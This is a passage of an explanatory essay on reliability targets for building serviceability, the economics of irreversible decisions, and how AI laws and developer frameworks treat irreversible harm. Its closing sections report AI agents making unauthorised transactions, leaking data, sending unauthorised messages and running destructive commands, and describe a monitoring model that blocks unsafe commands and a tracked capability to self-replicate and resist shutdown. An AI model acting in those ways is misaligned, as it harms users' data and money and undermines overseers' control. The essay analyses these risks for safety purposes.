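Van Nierop varied the ratio of the cost of a failure to the cost of one unit of the design variable from 0.5 to 100, and the standard deviation of the effect from 5% to 50% of its average. The best β rose as failures became more expensive and as the effect became more predictable. Van Nierop judged a β of 1.5 reasonable in practice where the cost ratio is fairly low.

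A rough calculation of the same kind shows what "fairly low" might mean. Let d be a floor's stiffness relative to a floor whose typical sag exactly equals the limit, and suppose the sag follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with spread V. If each unit of d costs C₁ and a failure costs C_f, the best β satisfies

C_f/C₁ = V·e^(βV)/φ(β)

| Spread of the sag (V) | Failure costs 3C₁ | Failure costs 10C₁ | Failure costs 100C₁ |
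|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

A target β of 1.5 suits a floor whose sag is moderately uncertain and whose failure costs a few times as much as doubling its stiffness. If failure costs a hundred times as much, the best β is between 2.5 and 3.4, and a target of 1.5 would allow failures ten to nearly two hundred times as often as the best β would. So 1.5 is defensible for a cracked office partition but probably too low for a tank whose leaks would close a factory.

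Van Nierop also analysed two specific structures, a water tank governed by cracking and a simple beam governed by sag. The best β for each differed from the generic value for the same costs. Lenner, Viljoen and van Nierop (2018), in *A comparative study of target reliability index derivation for reinforced concrete structures*, traced the difference to how effectively the design variable reduces the chance of failure. The generic method assumes this effect is nearly linear, but it may not be in real structures.

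The higher collapse target that Way and colleagues calculated for a buckling column has the same cause. They suggest adding 0.2 to 0.4 to the generic target when resistance grows with the square of the design variable, but leave the corresponding values for serviceability to future research.

Part of their correction may come from how they count costs. In their steel rod example, they assume that cost is proportional to the radius, but strength and the amount of steel both grow with the square of the radius. If the owner pays by weight, strength is proportional to cost again and the correction disappears. For a slab, the advantage is real because stiffness grows much faster than the amount of concrete.

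### How reliable are beams that meet the codes?

If committees had back-calibrated the serviceability targets, designs that follow the codes should cluster around them. Stewart (1996), in *Serviceability Reliability Analysis of Reinforced Concrete Structures*, checked this for concrete beams. Codes often let designers skip the sag calculation if a beam is deep enough for its span. Stewart sized beams by the Australian, British and American versions of this rule, then simulated their sag many times with randomly drawn inputs. He included immediate sag, creep, and shrinkage as the concrete dries, and counted how often the total exceeded the allowable limit over the building's life and over each eight-year tenancy.

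The three national rules gave significantly different reliabilities. Stewart's explanation is that nobody had calibrated them.

Honfi made a similar check of the Eurocodes, using simple beams of steel, concrete and timber and changing how much of the total load was variable (people and furniture). β rose with the share of variable load for steel beams. Concrete beams had quite a high chance of exceeding the sag limit, especially when most of the load was variable. Values of β were below EN 1990's yearly target of 2.9 for irreversible limit states. The journal version, *Reliability of beams according to Eurocodes in serviceability limit state* (Honfi, Mårtensson and Thelandersson, 2011), concludes that β is "often below" the code's value.

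Earlier North American studies that Honfi reviews found departures from the targets in both directions. Galambos and Ellingwood calculated that steel roofs were considerably less likely than steel floors to exceed their sag limits, and suggested checking roofs with only 75% of the code's snow load. Foschi and colleagues aimed for a β of 2.0 in single timber floor members. Reaching it would have required an average correction factor of about 0.5, or roughly twice the stiffness. They ignored the support each joist gets from neighbouring joists, so real timber floors probably do better.

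In 1999, a Nordic committee found that reliability against collapse under the draft Eurocodes was also uneven. It varied significantly between materials and strayed from the target of 4.7, and the committee adjusted the safety factors to make it more uniform. Honfi knew of no earlier study of the Eurocodes' serviceability reliability, so there had been little basis for a similar adjustment.

### A sharp limit and a blurred one

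Stewart treated the sag limit as exact. A strict limit and a loose one then give the same β, because the designer makes each beam just stiff enough to meet its own limit. National recommendations for the total sag of an ordinary steel floor beam range from 1/400 of the span in Finland to 1/200 in France, or 20 mm and 40 mm on an eight-metre span. By this method, a Finnish and a French beam could have the same β even though the French one sags twice as far. The calculated β reflects the chance of exceeding the recommended limit, which may differ greatly from the chance that a wall cracks or a tenant complains.

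Honfi therefore treats the limit as uncertain too. He collects estimates of the sag at which problems begin, using field data for concrete and the judgement of experienced designers for steel.

| Kind of trouble | Average sag at which it begins | On an eight-metre span | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice the sag (concrete) | 1/130 of span | 62 mm | 42% of average |
| Partition damage (concrete) | 1/185 of span | 43 mm | 57% |
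| Sag looks objectionable (steel) | 1/125 of span | 64 mm | 45% |
| Cladding damage (steel) | 1/175 of span | 46 mm | 45% |

The averages are well above the usual code limits, but the spread is wide. The averages also help explain why occupants of the Sydney offices tolerated a visible sag of 40 to 50 mm.

The same data can test the partition example, in which the expected sag was 10 mm against a limit of 16 mm. The field figures count total sag, so the 4 mm that occurred before the wall went up must be added to both numbers. Under Honfi's distribution for partition damage, about one wall in six would crack before the floor reached its limit. Averaged over all the amounts the floor might sag, the chance of a crack is about 8%. That is close to the 6.7% for an exact limit, but the agreement is partly luck, because the walls that crack below the limit are partly offset by the majority that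 survive beyond it.

### Cracks, and a small building in Brazil

Crack widths give the best support for a target β of 1.5. In *Towards optimum design for crack width limit states*, Sykora, Holicky and Markova (2018) calculated the reliability of concrete structures that hold water, where the permitted crack width often governs the design. They found that current codes "seem to be well calibrated" to a β of 1.5. Uncertainty in the formula that predicts crack width and in the thickness of the concrete covering the steel had the most influence on the result. Their result shows that the codes agree with the target, but not that 1.5 is the best value. Sykora and colleagues list the choice of target among the questions that need more research.

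Whether a structure meets its target can also depend on the formula used. *Probabilistic Analysis of Crack Width* (2000) examined a slab that met the crack requirements of Eurocode 2, the Eurocode for concrete. The slab's β was satisfactory when calculated with the Eurocode formula, but fell below 1.5 with the formula from a 1990 European model code.

In the most recent of these calculations, *Reliability analysis of serviceability limit states of beams*, Nunes, Lima Junior and Lima (2024) designed the concrete beams of a two-storey house, with about 45 m² per floor, to the 2023 Brazilian code. They then calculated the chance that each beam would sag by more than 1/250 of its span, or develop cracks wider than 0.3 mm, within fifty years.

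For crack width, Nunes and colleagues assume that the formula's error has a standard deviation of 38%. If that were the only uncertainty, a crack predicted to be about 0.19 mm wide would have a 6.7% chance of exceeding 0.3 mm.

Nunes and colleagues found β values far above the lifetime target of 1.5, ranging from 2.58 to 10.78 for sag and from 3.54 to 9.65 for cracking. Even the worst beam had only about a 1 in 200 chance of sagging too much over fifty years, while the target allows 1 in 15. They compare their fifty-year results with a one-year target of 3.0, which makes the worst beams look less reliable than they are. They attribute the excess reliability to the light loads on such a small building. Every beam also has the same cross-section, 14 cm by 30 cm, regardless of its load.

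These studies don't support a general conclusion about whether structures meet their serviceability targets. Lightly loaded beams can far exceed the targets, the water-retaining structures come close to 1.5, and Eurocode beams designed right up to their sag limits often fall short.

### Bridges that kept sagging

After the collapse in Palau, Zdeněk Bažant's group and others collected long-term measurements from 69 large concrete bridges built in segments. According to *Long-term shrinkage prediction from theoretical considerations and data analysis*, most of them sagged excessively, and the sag grew logarithmically with no sign of levelling off. Under logarithmic growth, a bridge sags as much between its tenth and hundredth years as between its first and tenth.

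The researchers did not choose the 69 bridges at random, so the survey cannot show what share of such bridges sags too much. *Time-Dependent Analysis of Precast Segmental Bridges* (Giaccu, Solinas and colleagues, 2021) quotes Bažant and Hubler as writing that "many more surely exist", but the quoted passage does not give the total number of bridges of this type.

Giaccu and colleagues describe two more bridges, the Navile and the Sa Pruna, on the east coast of Sardinia. To save money, the builders used a single launching gantry, which led to an unusual layout with free-hanging ends. Large deformations appeared soon after the bridges opened. The sag was irreversible. Engineers later had to add supports, steel tendons and carbon fibre, and these repairs, unlike those in Palau, made the bridges usable again.

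An industry survey is more favourable. *Durability Survey of Segmental Concrete Bridges* (Miller, 1995) reports that the American Segmental Bridge Institute identified 194 segmental structures in North America and evaluated inspection reports for 96 of them. All 96 had condition ratings of 5 (fair) or better, on a scale where 9 is excellent. Both surveys can be right, since inspectors mainly rate deterioration, and a sagging bridge can still be in sound condition. The oldest bridge in Miller's survey was also less than thirty years old.

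Predictions of long-term sag can be far too low. Borges, Slobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of creep and shrinkage models in predicting deflection and prestress losses*, compared 44 years of measurements on a three-span Dutch bridge with four models of creep and shrinkage. The 2004 and 2023 editions of Eurocode 2 and an international model code from 2010 all underestimated the sag by about 75%. The fourth model, which Bažant's group developed partly from the bridge survey, underestimated it by about 35%.

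The main reason is probably a lack of long tests. About 94% of the available laboratory tests of creep and shrinkage last less than six years, and only 3% last more than twelve. Giaccu and colleagues point out that the creep curve in the 2010 model code eventually flattens, while the curve in an earlier model from Bažant's group keeps rising. Either curve can fit the results of short tests, but the two diverge over the life of a bridge.

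Ordinary floors are much less sensitive to creep than long bridges, so a fourfold error is unlikely in floors, but a smaller error would still matter. In the partition example, creep accounts for 7.4 mm of sag. If creep were 50% greater than calculated, the expected sag would rise by 3.7 mm. β would then be about 0.6 instead of the 1.5 the designer calculated, and the chance of a cracked wall would be about 28% instead of 6.7%.

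### What engineers and owners report about buildings

For buildings, Honfi describes two surveys by Reid. In 1978, Reid asked structural engineers which serviceability problems mattered most in practice. They named sagging slabs and beams, poor durability, sway, vibration and cracked slabs. The main causes included decaying materials, creep, water collecting on roofs and moving loads. Reid concluded that gradual effects were much more important than designers generally assumed, which fits the later evidence from bridges.

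Two years later, Reid interviewed large property developers. They had seen corroded garage floors, leaking roofs, sagging floors and doors jammed by pavement that frost had lifted, but they did not regard the risks as significant. This gives some support to low targets, because the people who pay for stiffness did not think they needed more. But tenants often bore the risks, which suggests that the developers were not counting all the costs. Commercial developers were more averse to such problems, perhaps because they had more to lose from unhappy tenants.

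Honfi later interviewed 19 structural engineers in southern Sweden, where the old national code gave little guidance on serviceability. Sag and vibration often governed their designs, but many of the engineers were unsure how to design for them. None of these surveys compared the number of failures with the number of buildings, so they cannot be used to check whether about one structure in fifteen suffers lasting damage.

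### What the calculated probabilities leave out

Load data are a weak point. Surveyors weigh the furniture and count the people in a building on a normal day, so they miss short-lived peaks, such as when people gather for a party or furniture is piled into one room during redecoration. Modellers have to make assumptions about these peaks. When Honfi recalculated the sag of timber office floors with a different load model, his recommended limit for preventing damage relaxed from 1/600 to 1/400 of the span, or from 13 to 20 mm on an eight-metre floor. Honfi (2020), in *Time-variant reliability of timber beams according to Eurocodes considering long-term deflections*, adds that the probability of failure depends strongly on the order in which loads arrive.

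Many calculations also assume that the structure does not deteriorate. *Serviceability reliability of reinforced concrete beams with corroded reinforcement* explains that corrosion cracks the surrounding concrete and weakens its bond with the steel. The beam becomes less stiff and may sag past its limit long after passing its design check. Other omissions make the calculations too pessimistic. Most studies analyse one beam on its own, but in a real floor the neighbouring beams carry part of the load, and partitions can also stiffen the slab.

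The calculated probabilities don't account for human error, which matters most where they are smallest. The highest β in the Brazilian house, 10.78, corresponds to a failure probability of about 2 in a billion billion billion. The chance that a builder leaves out a reinforcing bar or removes the props too early is far larger. A calculated probability of 6.7% is less affected, because a 1% chance of a serious mistake would add at most one percentage point.

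## Does irreversibility matter beyond the size of the loss?

Under the cost reasoning behind the codes, lasting damage gets a higher target reliability (β) only because it usually costs more. If a brief nuisance and a permanent crack cost the owner the same, they would get the same β. Since the 1970s, economists have argued that irreversibility can also matter because people learn. Someone who takes an irreversible step loses the chance to change course when better information arrives. The value of keeping that chance is called option value.

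Economists call a decision irreversible when undoing it would be impossible or very expensive. This is closer to "not correctable" than to what engineers mean by the word. An engineer would call a crack irreversible even if a decorator could fill it in a day, but an economist probably would not.

### A project that may do harm

Suppose a project earns 10 in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of also causing 40 of harm in the second. At the end of the first period, the owner will learn whether it would cause the harm, even if the project has not started.

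| Choice | If harmless (60%) | If harmful (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, able to withdraw | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Start now, unable to withdraw | 20 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

An owner should start the project now if they can withdraw from it and wait if they cannot, even though the odds and the harm the project would do if it ran are the same in both cases.

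Part of the difference is a larger expected loss, since a project that nobody can stop does more damage on average. That alone would not justify waiting, because even the unstoppable project is worth 4, which is better than never starting. Waiting is better only because the owner expects to learn something. Without new information, a project started in the second period would earn 10 and cause 16 in harm on average, so an owner who waited would never start, and waiting would be worth nothing.

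Waiting gives up 10 in earnings but removes a 40% chance of being stuck with a net loss of 30, an expected saving of 12. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for business investment, which is to commit only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information it brings. In this example, the prospect of learning changes the decision only if the chance of harm is between a third and a half. Below a third, the owner should start at once even if the project can't be stopped, and above a half, the owner should not start at once even if there is nothing to learn.

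The option to withdraw can be worth having even if withdrawing is expensive. If it costs 25, starting now is worth 6, the same as waiting, so the owner should start now if withdrawing would cost less than 25.

### Forests, farms and savings

The classic statement is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) recounts their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities don't yet know the costs and benefits of logging, they should count losing the option to keep the forest as a cost of cutting it. In the project example, the option to wait and learn is worth 6, so the unstoppable project's apparent value of 4 falls to −2.

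Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk. A planner who assumed the project's harm was certain to be 16 would expect to gain 4 by starting and nothing by waiting, and so would start.

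The OECD calls this benefit quasi-option value, because economists also use "option value" in other senses. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn. The learning also has to be fairly dependable. If the truth might not come out during the first period, waiting is worth 6 times the chance that it will, so that chance must exceed two thirds for waiting to beat an immediate start.

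Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) examined how far the result extends. The result always holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the one above. Someone who has already committed cannot use later information, so the prospect of better information leaves the value of committing unchanged. It can raise but not lower the value of staying flexible, so it can tip the decision towards waiting but never towards committing.

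The result also holds for a planner who can pave over any share of some farmland, if the total benefit is the sum of the benefits in the two periods. The better the information to come, the less land the planner should pave at first. Similarly, a firm that can order machines now, or later at a higher price, should order fewer now.

The prospect of learning more does not always lead people to keep their options open, as savings show. Spending is irreversible because money spent today is not available tomorrow, so people who expect to learn more about future returns have a reason to save more and use the information later. But the information also makes them better off in future, which is a reason to spend more today. Epstein shows that the outcome depends on α, a measure of how strongly people dislike risk. Savings rise if α is below 1 and fall if it is above 1.

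For example, suppose savings keep their value in the first period, then either double or halve in the second with equal probability, and the saver values all periods equally. Expecting to learn the return before the next spending decision slightly raises the share of wealth they save when α is 0.5, from 68.0% to 68.6%, and slightly lowers it when α is 2, from 67.9% to 67.6%.

Similarly, when a firm must order machines before it hires workers, better information about prices can make the machine order smaller or larger. The order should shrink if workers can easily do the machines' job, but it can grow if machines and workers are useful only together.

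A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Engineers still have reason to be careful with this result, because slab thickness, like the amount saved, is a matter of degree.

### Why codes for ordinary buildings can mostly ignore it

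A code committee sets one target for thousands of similar floors. A designer who postponed one of them for a year would learn very little about how it will creep, because concrete starts to creep only once it carries load. Engineers learn about creep from older floors, and they will do so whether or not this one is built on time.

Delay also costs more than the cracking it could prevent. On the earlier figures, a partition costs €7,700 to repair and has a 6.7% chance of cracking, so the expected loss is about €500. Delaying a €10 million building by a year loses €600,000 in income. Even if the delay prevented all cracking in a hundred partitions, the expected saving would be only about €52,000.

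Serviceability losses are familiar, and much of the uncertainty is ordinary variation in materials and loads, which tends to average out over many buildings. A code committee can also largely reverse its decision if it sets the reliability target too low. Owners will see more cracked walls than expected, and the committee can raise the target in the next edition. Existing floors will keep their old thickness, but most owners can repair the damage or live with it.

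This reasoning is weaker when the same mistake affects many structures at once, as happened when formulas underestimated creep in long concrete bridges. Building a few structures first, or leaving room to strengthen them later, then has option value. Learning from other structures also requires their owners and engineers to publish what went wrong, but Palau released its bridge records only years after the collapse.

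### Sunstein on irreversible harm

Option value has also been a basis for legal proposals. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is should pay something now for the option of preventing it later. In the 2008 essay, Sunstein cites the judge Richard Posner's argument that moderate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions buy the option to slow global warming more cheaply in future.

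An irreversible harm may also just be a more serious one. Air pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people temporarily ill, and we don't need a theory of learning to explain why. Structural codes treat irreversibility this way, as part of how serious a failure is.

Sunstein adds another meaning of irreversibility that neither the codes nor option value captures. When a species dies out, people lose something unique, which they do not value in the same way as money. He does not conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, since people constantly trade them off against other goods and will pay only a limited amount to protect a species. In a building, a plasterer can repair a crack in a painted ceiling, but the original painting may be irreplaceable, and the repair cost would be a poor measure of that loss. Similarly, the figure of about $500,000 that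 Rackwitz calculated for each death averted can guide spending on safety without implying that a life is interchangeable with money.

Sunstein argues that the term "irreversible" is useful only for lasting changes that are large and harmful. This is his reply to the objection that every act is irreversible because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, for example, has lost the afternoon for good. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it does not call for a special legal principle.

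This reply makes irreversibility depend heavily on seriousness, but option value is still a separate consideration. In the project example, the owner who waits also loses the first period's 10 for good. But the owner knows about that loss in advance and can still choose what to do in the second period, which is impossible once the unstoppable project has started.

A harder objection is that precaution can itself cause irreversible losses. Sunstein gives the example of replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Nobody can recover the money spent on equipment for reducing emissions, either, if the equipment later proves unnecessary. In an American court case, blocking a logging road to protect a forest could have stopped the removal of diseased trees and let the infection spread.

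Waiting can also mean losing the opportunity. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will take over the project during the first period, waiting is worth 3 instead of 6, and the owner should start now even without a way out. A building owner faces irreversible costs either way. Extra concrete is a sunk cost, but adding stiffness later costs much more. If a unit of β costs €1,000 during construction and €10,000 afterwards, the owner should buy it during construction when the chance of needing it later is above 10%, ignoring interest.

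Sunstein answers that regulators have to compare the size and likelihood of the irreversible losses on each side. For climate change, he judges that the harm from warming justifies the sunk costs of reducing emissions. This seems right, but it means regulators need more than irreversibility to decide whether to act or wait. He also points out that future generations will probably be richer and know more, which favours leaving some problems to them, provided the delay does not take away their means of solving them.

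Flexibility can also be undesirable. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, and a government may likewise bind itself to guard against short-sightedness or pressure from interest groups. A decision that is formally reversible may also be hard to undo in practice. Sunstein describes a ruling in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that officials should study a project's environmental effects before they start, because they are reluctant to tear it down once it exists. In the project example, starting now is worth 10 instead of 16 if there is only an even chance that the owner would actually withdraw.

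### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

So far, the owner has learned the truth by waiting. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people often learn it only by trying things. His *Trial Without Error* (1979), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, rejected the demand that nobody try a new technology without a guarantee against mistakes. Doing nothing also carries risks. First models are rarely reliable, and people remove the faults as they gain experience. Fewer trials give them fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain.

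If only running the project can reveal whether it is harmful, waiting has no value, and even the unstoppable project is worth starting. But the owner might do better by starting with a small trial and deciding in the second period whether to expand it to full size. If the trial cannot be withdrawn, the result depends on whether a smaller trial does less harm.

| Size of the first trial | Value if harm shrinks with size | Value if any trial does the full harm |
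|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 5 | −3 |
| One tenth | 5.8 | −8.6 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If a smaller trial does less harm, the best trial is the smallest one that still shows whether the project is harmful. But if even a small trial can do all the damage, as releasing an organism that spreads by itself might, it carries the full risk and brings in only a fraction of the early earnings. The full-size project is then the only one worth starting, and only because the possible harm is modest compared with what the project earns. If the harm were 60 instead of 40, the full-size project would be worth −4, and it would be best not to start.

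Wildavsky recognised that trial and error works only while the errors stay small enough to survive. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of several books on risk, quotes his advice to "sample the unknown in small doses". *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) considers a situation in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

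Wildavsky called preventing harm in advance "anticipation" and recovering from it "resilience". *Risk and Safety*, an article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, says that anticipation requires people to know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight but more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and the ability to organise. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but considers resilience usually better. Short reports that he preferred anticipation only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it.

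Structural codes combine the two approaches in much this way. Engineers understand the main causes of collapse fairly well and know how to prevent them, so the codes guard against collapse in advance. The codes leave owners to correct more of the vibration and temporary sag after it appears, because an owner who finds that a floor vibrates too much can add damping or move an exercise class.

In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky also warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's ability to respond. He would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms. He would also avoid relying on a single source of energy, and was willing to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the industry. Variety helps only if the parts fail independently, a point Short makes about Wildavsky's argument for backup systems. Repeated inspections of a bridge also help only if they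 fail independently.

The difficult case is a harm that is both hard to predict and impossible to recover from. Wildavsky usually advises relying on resilience against unpredictable dangers, but resilience requires people to survive the error with enough resources left to respond. Anticipation requires knowledge they do not have. They can still keep trials small and separate if the harm from each one stays contained. Otherwise, they can only learn in some other way first or go without the project.

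Short argues that Wildavsky is too confident in trial and error in general. Wildavsky reasoned that society has become safer despite constant new hazards, so the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many of these hazards already existed and had only recently been discovered, and that government monitoring of public health probably helped make society safer. A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of errors that would destroy a society, because only societies that have avoided such errors survive to have a record. Short also objects that trial and error can be unfair, since the people harmed by a failed trial are often not those who chose to run it, and a benefit to society as a whole may be little comfort to them.

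## How do AI laws and developers treat harms that cannot be undone?

The main AI rules treat irreversibility as a reason for extra care. Unlike structural codes, European law and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google do not state how much rarer a permanent harm should be than a temporary one. Their criteria also mostly concern whether anyone could put the harm right in time, which is closer to correctability than to reversibility in the engineering sense.

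### European law

The EU AI Act imposes stricter rules on uses of AI listed as high-risk in its Annex III, such as screening job applicants. *Article 7* lets the European Commission add a use to this list if it belongs to an area the annex already covers and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

The Commission has to weigh eleven criteria when it judges the risk, including how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it. But outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". So if a faulty system made people ill for a week, the Commission could not treat the illness as easily reversible, even if everyone recovered.

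Because of this exception, the reversibility criterion can rarely separate one candidate use from another. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or rights, and harms of those kinds never count as easily reversible. The criterion might still matter for errors that people catch before any harm occurs, such as a wrong exam mark that a teacher corrects before anyone relies on it.

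Two other criteria deal more directly with correction. The Commission must consider whether a human can override a decision that may lead to harm, and whether existing law gives people effective redress other than damages. It must apply the same eleven criteria when it removes a use from the list. The article gives none of them a weight or a number. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the article now takes effect for Annex III uses on 2 December 2027.

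Separate obligations apply to the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers can meet those obligations by following the safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the code is voluntary.

The number the code attaches to irreversible harm is a reporting deadline. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, a signatory has two days to tell the EU's AI Office if its model has led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Two days after a power grid fails, engineers may not know whether the disruption is irreversible, so a cautious company would presumably report it anyway.

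### OpenAI's test for harms without a remedy

Developers of advanced models also publish their own rules for severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021, for example) and "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that people would feel the harm at once or no feasible measure could remedy it. OpenAI says it based the criteria partly on an earlier framework from Meta.

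A harm meets the last criterion if it is either sudden or infeasible to remedy, so only a gradual harm that people could repair fails it. For example, fraud that built up over ten years and that banks could learn to block would fail, even if the losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Slow damage that people can find and repair gets less protection in advance, as fatigue cracks in steel do.

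OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its framework doesn't set an acceptable probability for such harms. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leaders decide whether they do, on the advice of an internal safety group.

OpenAI considered whether harms could be remedied when choosing which risks to track. In 2025 it gave AI self-improvement its own category, partly because rapid progress in AI research could be hard to track and perhaps impossible to remedy. If a model reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two thresholds, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. It had not yet specified those safeguards in the 2025 text, and it committed to halting further development until it had.

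The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to the requirement that a risk meet all five criteria. An irreversible harm would fall outside the tracked categories if nobody could measure the capability behind it. OpenAI partly meets this objection with a second list of capabilities, which it studies but does not yet track in full. One is a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. Still, requiring measurability before giving a permanent harm the fullest attention is a weakness, because the least measurable dangers are often the hardest to prepare for. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

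### Google and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate test for irreversibility. But when Google decides how strongly developers should protect a model's weights, it considers whether society could defend itself or adapt if someone stole them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards. Google uses security levels from the research organisation RAND, and higher levels protect against more capable attackers.

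| What the model can do | Security level | Google's view of recovery after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some defences are hard to build |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defence and adaptation could limit the harm |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly and social defences are viable |
| Greatly accelerate AI research | 3 | Effects may be long-lasting |
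| Fully automate AI research | 4 | Could be catastrophic without an effective defence |

Google assigns weapons and cyberattacks the same security level, although it considers weapons harder to defend against. It reasons that the groups who would gain most from help with weapons have limited resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the model. The low probability of theft thus offsets the difficulty of recovery. The levels rank the strength of protection, not the likelihood of theft. Google may also accept weaker security if other public models can already do the same things, because protecting one more model would then achieve little.

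Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out five ways to deploy a model, from internal use to open release, in which anyone can download the weights. In a "controlled deployment", Meta gives the model to a limited percentage of a product's users before making it widely available. If Meta moves a model from closed to open release, it has to update its published risk report. A new assessment makes sense at this point because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded.

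### How an ordinary instruction destroys data

The frameworks deal with catastrophes, but the same distinction applies to the everyday work of AI agents, which are models that act through software, for example by editing files, sending emails or buying things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations. Two of the four commands it lists bypass the normal safeguards of Git, the program most developers use to keep old versions of their work.

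| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf` | Deletes files and folders without moving them to a recycle bin |
| `git reset --hard` | Discards edits that Git has not yet saved |
| `git clean -xfd` | Deletes files that Git was never told to keep |
| `git push --force` | Replaces the shared history with the agent's own version |

Git can restore anything it has saved, so most coding mistakes are easy to correct. Resetting and cleaning are dangerous because they remove work Git has not saved. A forced push is less final, since a colleague may still have a copy of the old history.

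Developers can keep an AI agent's mistakes correctable with snapshots or undo logs. A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. If the system takes one every hour, restoring the latest loses at most an hour's work. An undo log is more precise because it records the old value before each change, so the system can work backwards to the point just before the mistake. Both methods fail if the agent can delete these records along with the data, so the snapshots and log need to be stored where the agent cannot reach them.

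Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so agents need other protection for actions that affect the outside world. One method is a sandbox, a closed area of the computer where the agent works. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can edit files only in the current project and cannot access the internet. A sandbox limits what a mistake can affect, but it does not make mistakes reversible. An agent in a sandbox can still delete a project's only copy of a file.

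Another method is to make the agent ask first. Under OpenAI's confirmation policy, an agent must get the user's approval before it makes a purchase or sends certain messages. Asking before every step would be impractical, because users who approve hundreds of harmless steps will stop reading the requests. Suppose reading a request takes ten cents' worth of the user's time. If the action might destroy work worth $300, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 3,000. If the user could undo the action for five cents, asking is never worthwhile, because it costs more than the mistake would.

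With a feature called Auto-review, OpenAI's Codex can also have a second model, instead of the user, check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If the second model classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and instructs the agent not to attempt anything similar.

### Does asking first work?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a direct test of the confirmation policy. OpenAI placed agents in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales tools, and gave them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, with its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

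| Unwanted outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

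(Some rows exceed the overall rate, so each percentage presumably refers only to the tests relevant to that outcome.)

The policy more than halved Sol's unwanted outcomes. It cut unauthorised transactions by 81%, but data leaks by only 38% and messages to outsiders by 35%. It was therefore less effective against leaks, which can't be undone, than against unauthorised payments, which a bank can sometimes reverse. Destructive actions fell to zero, although they were already rare.

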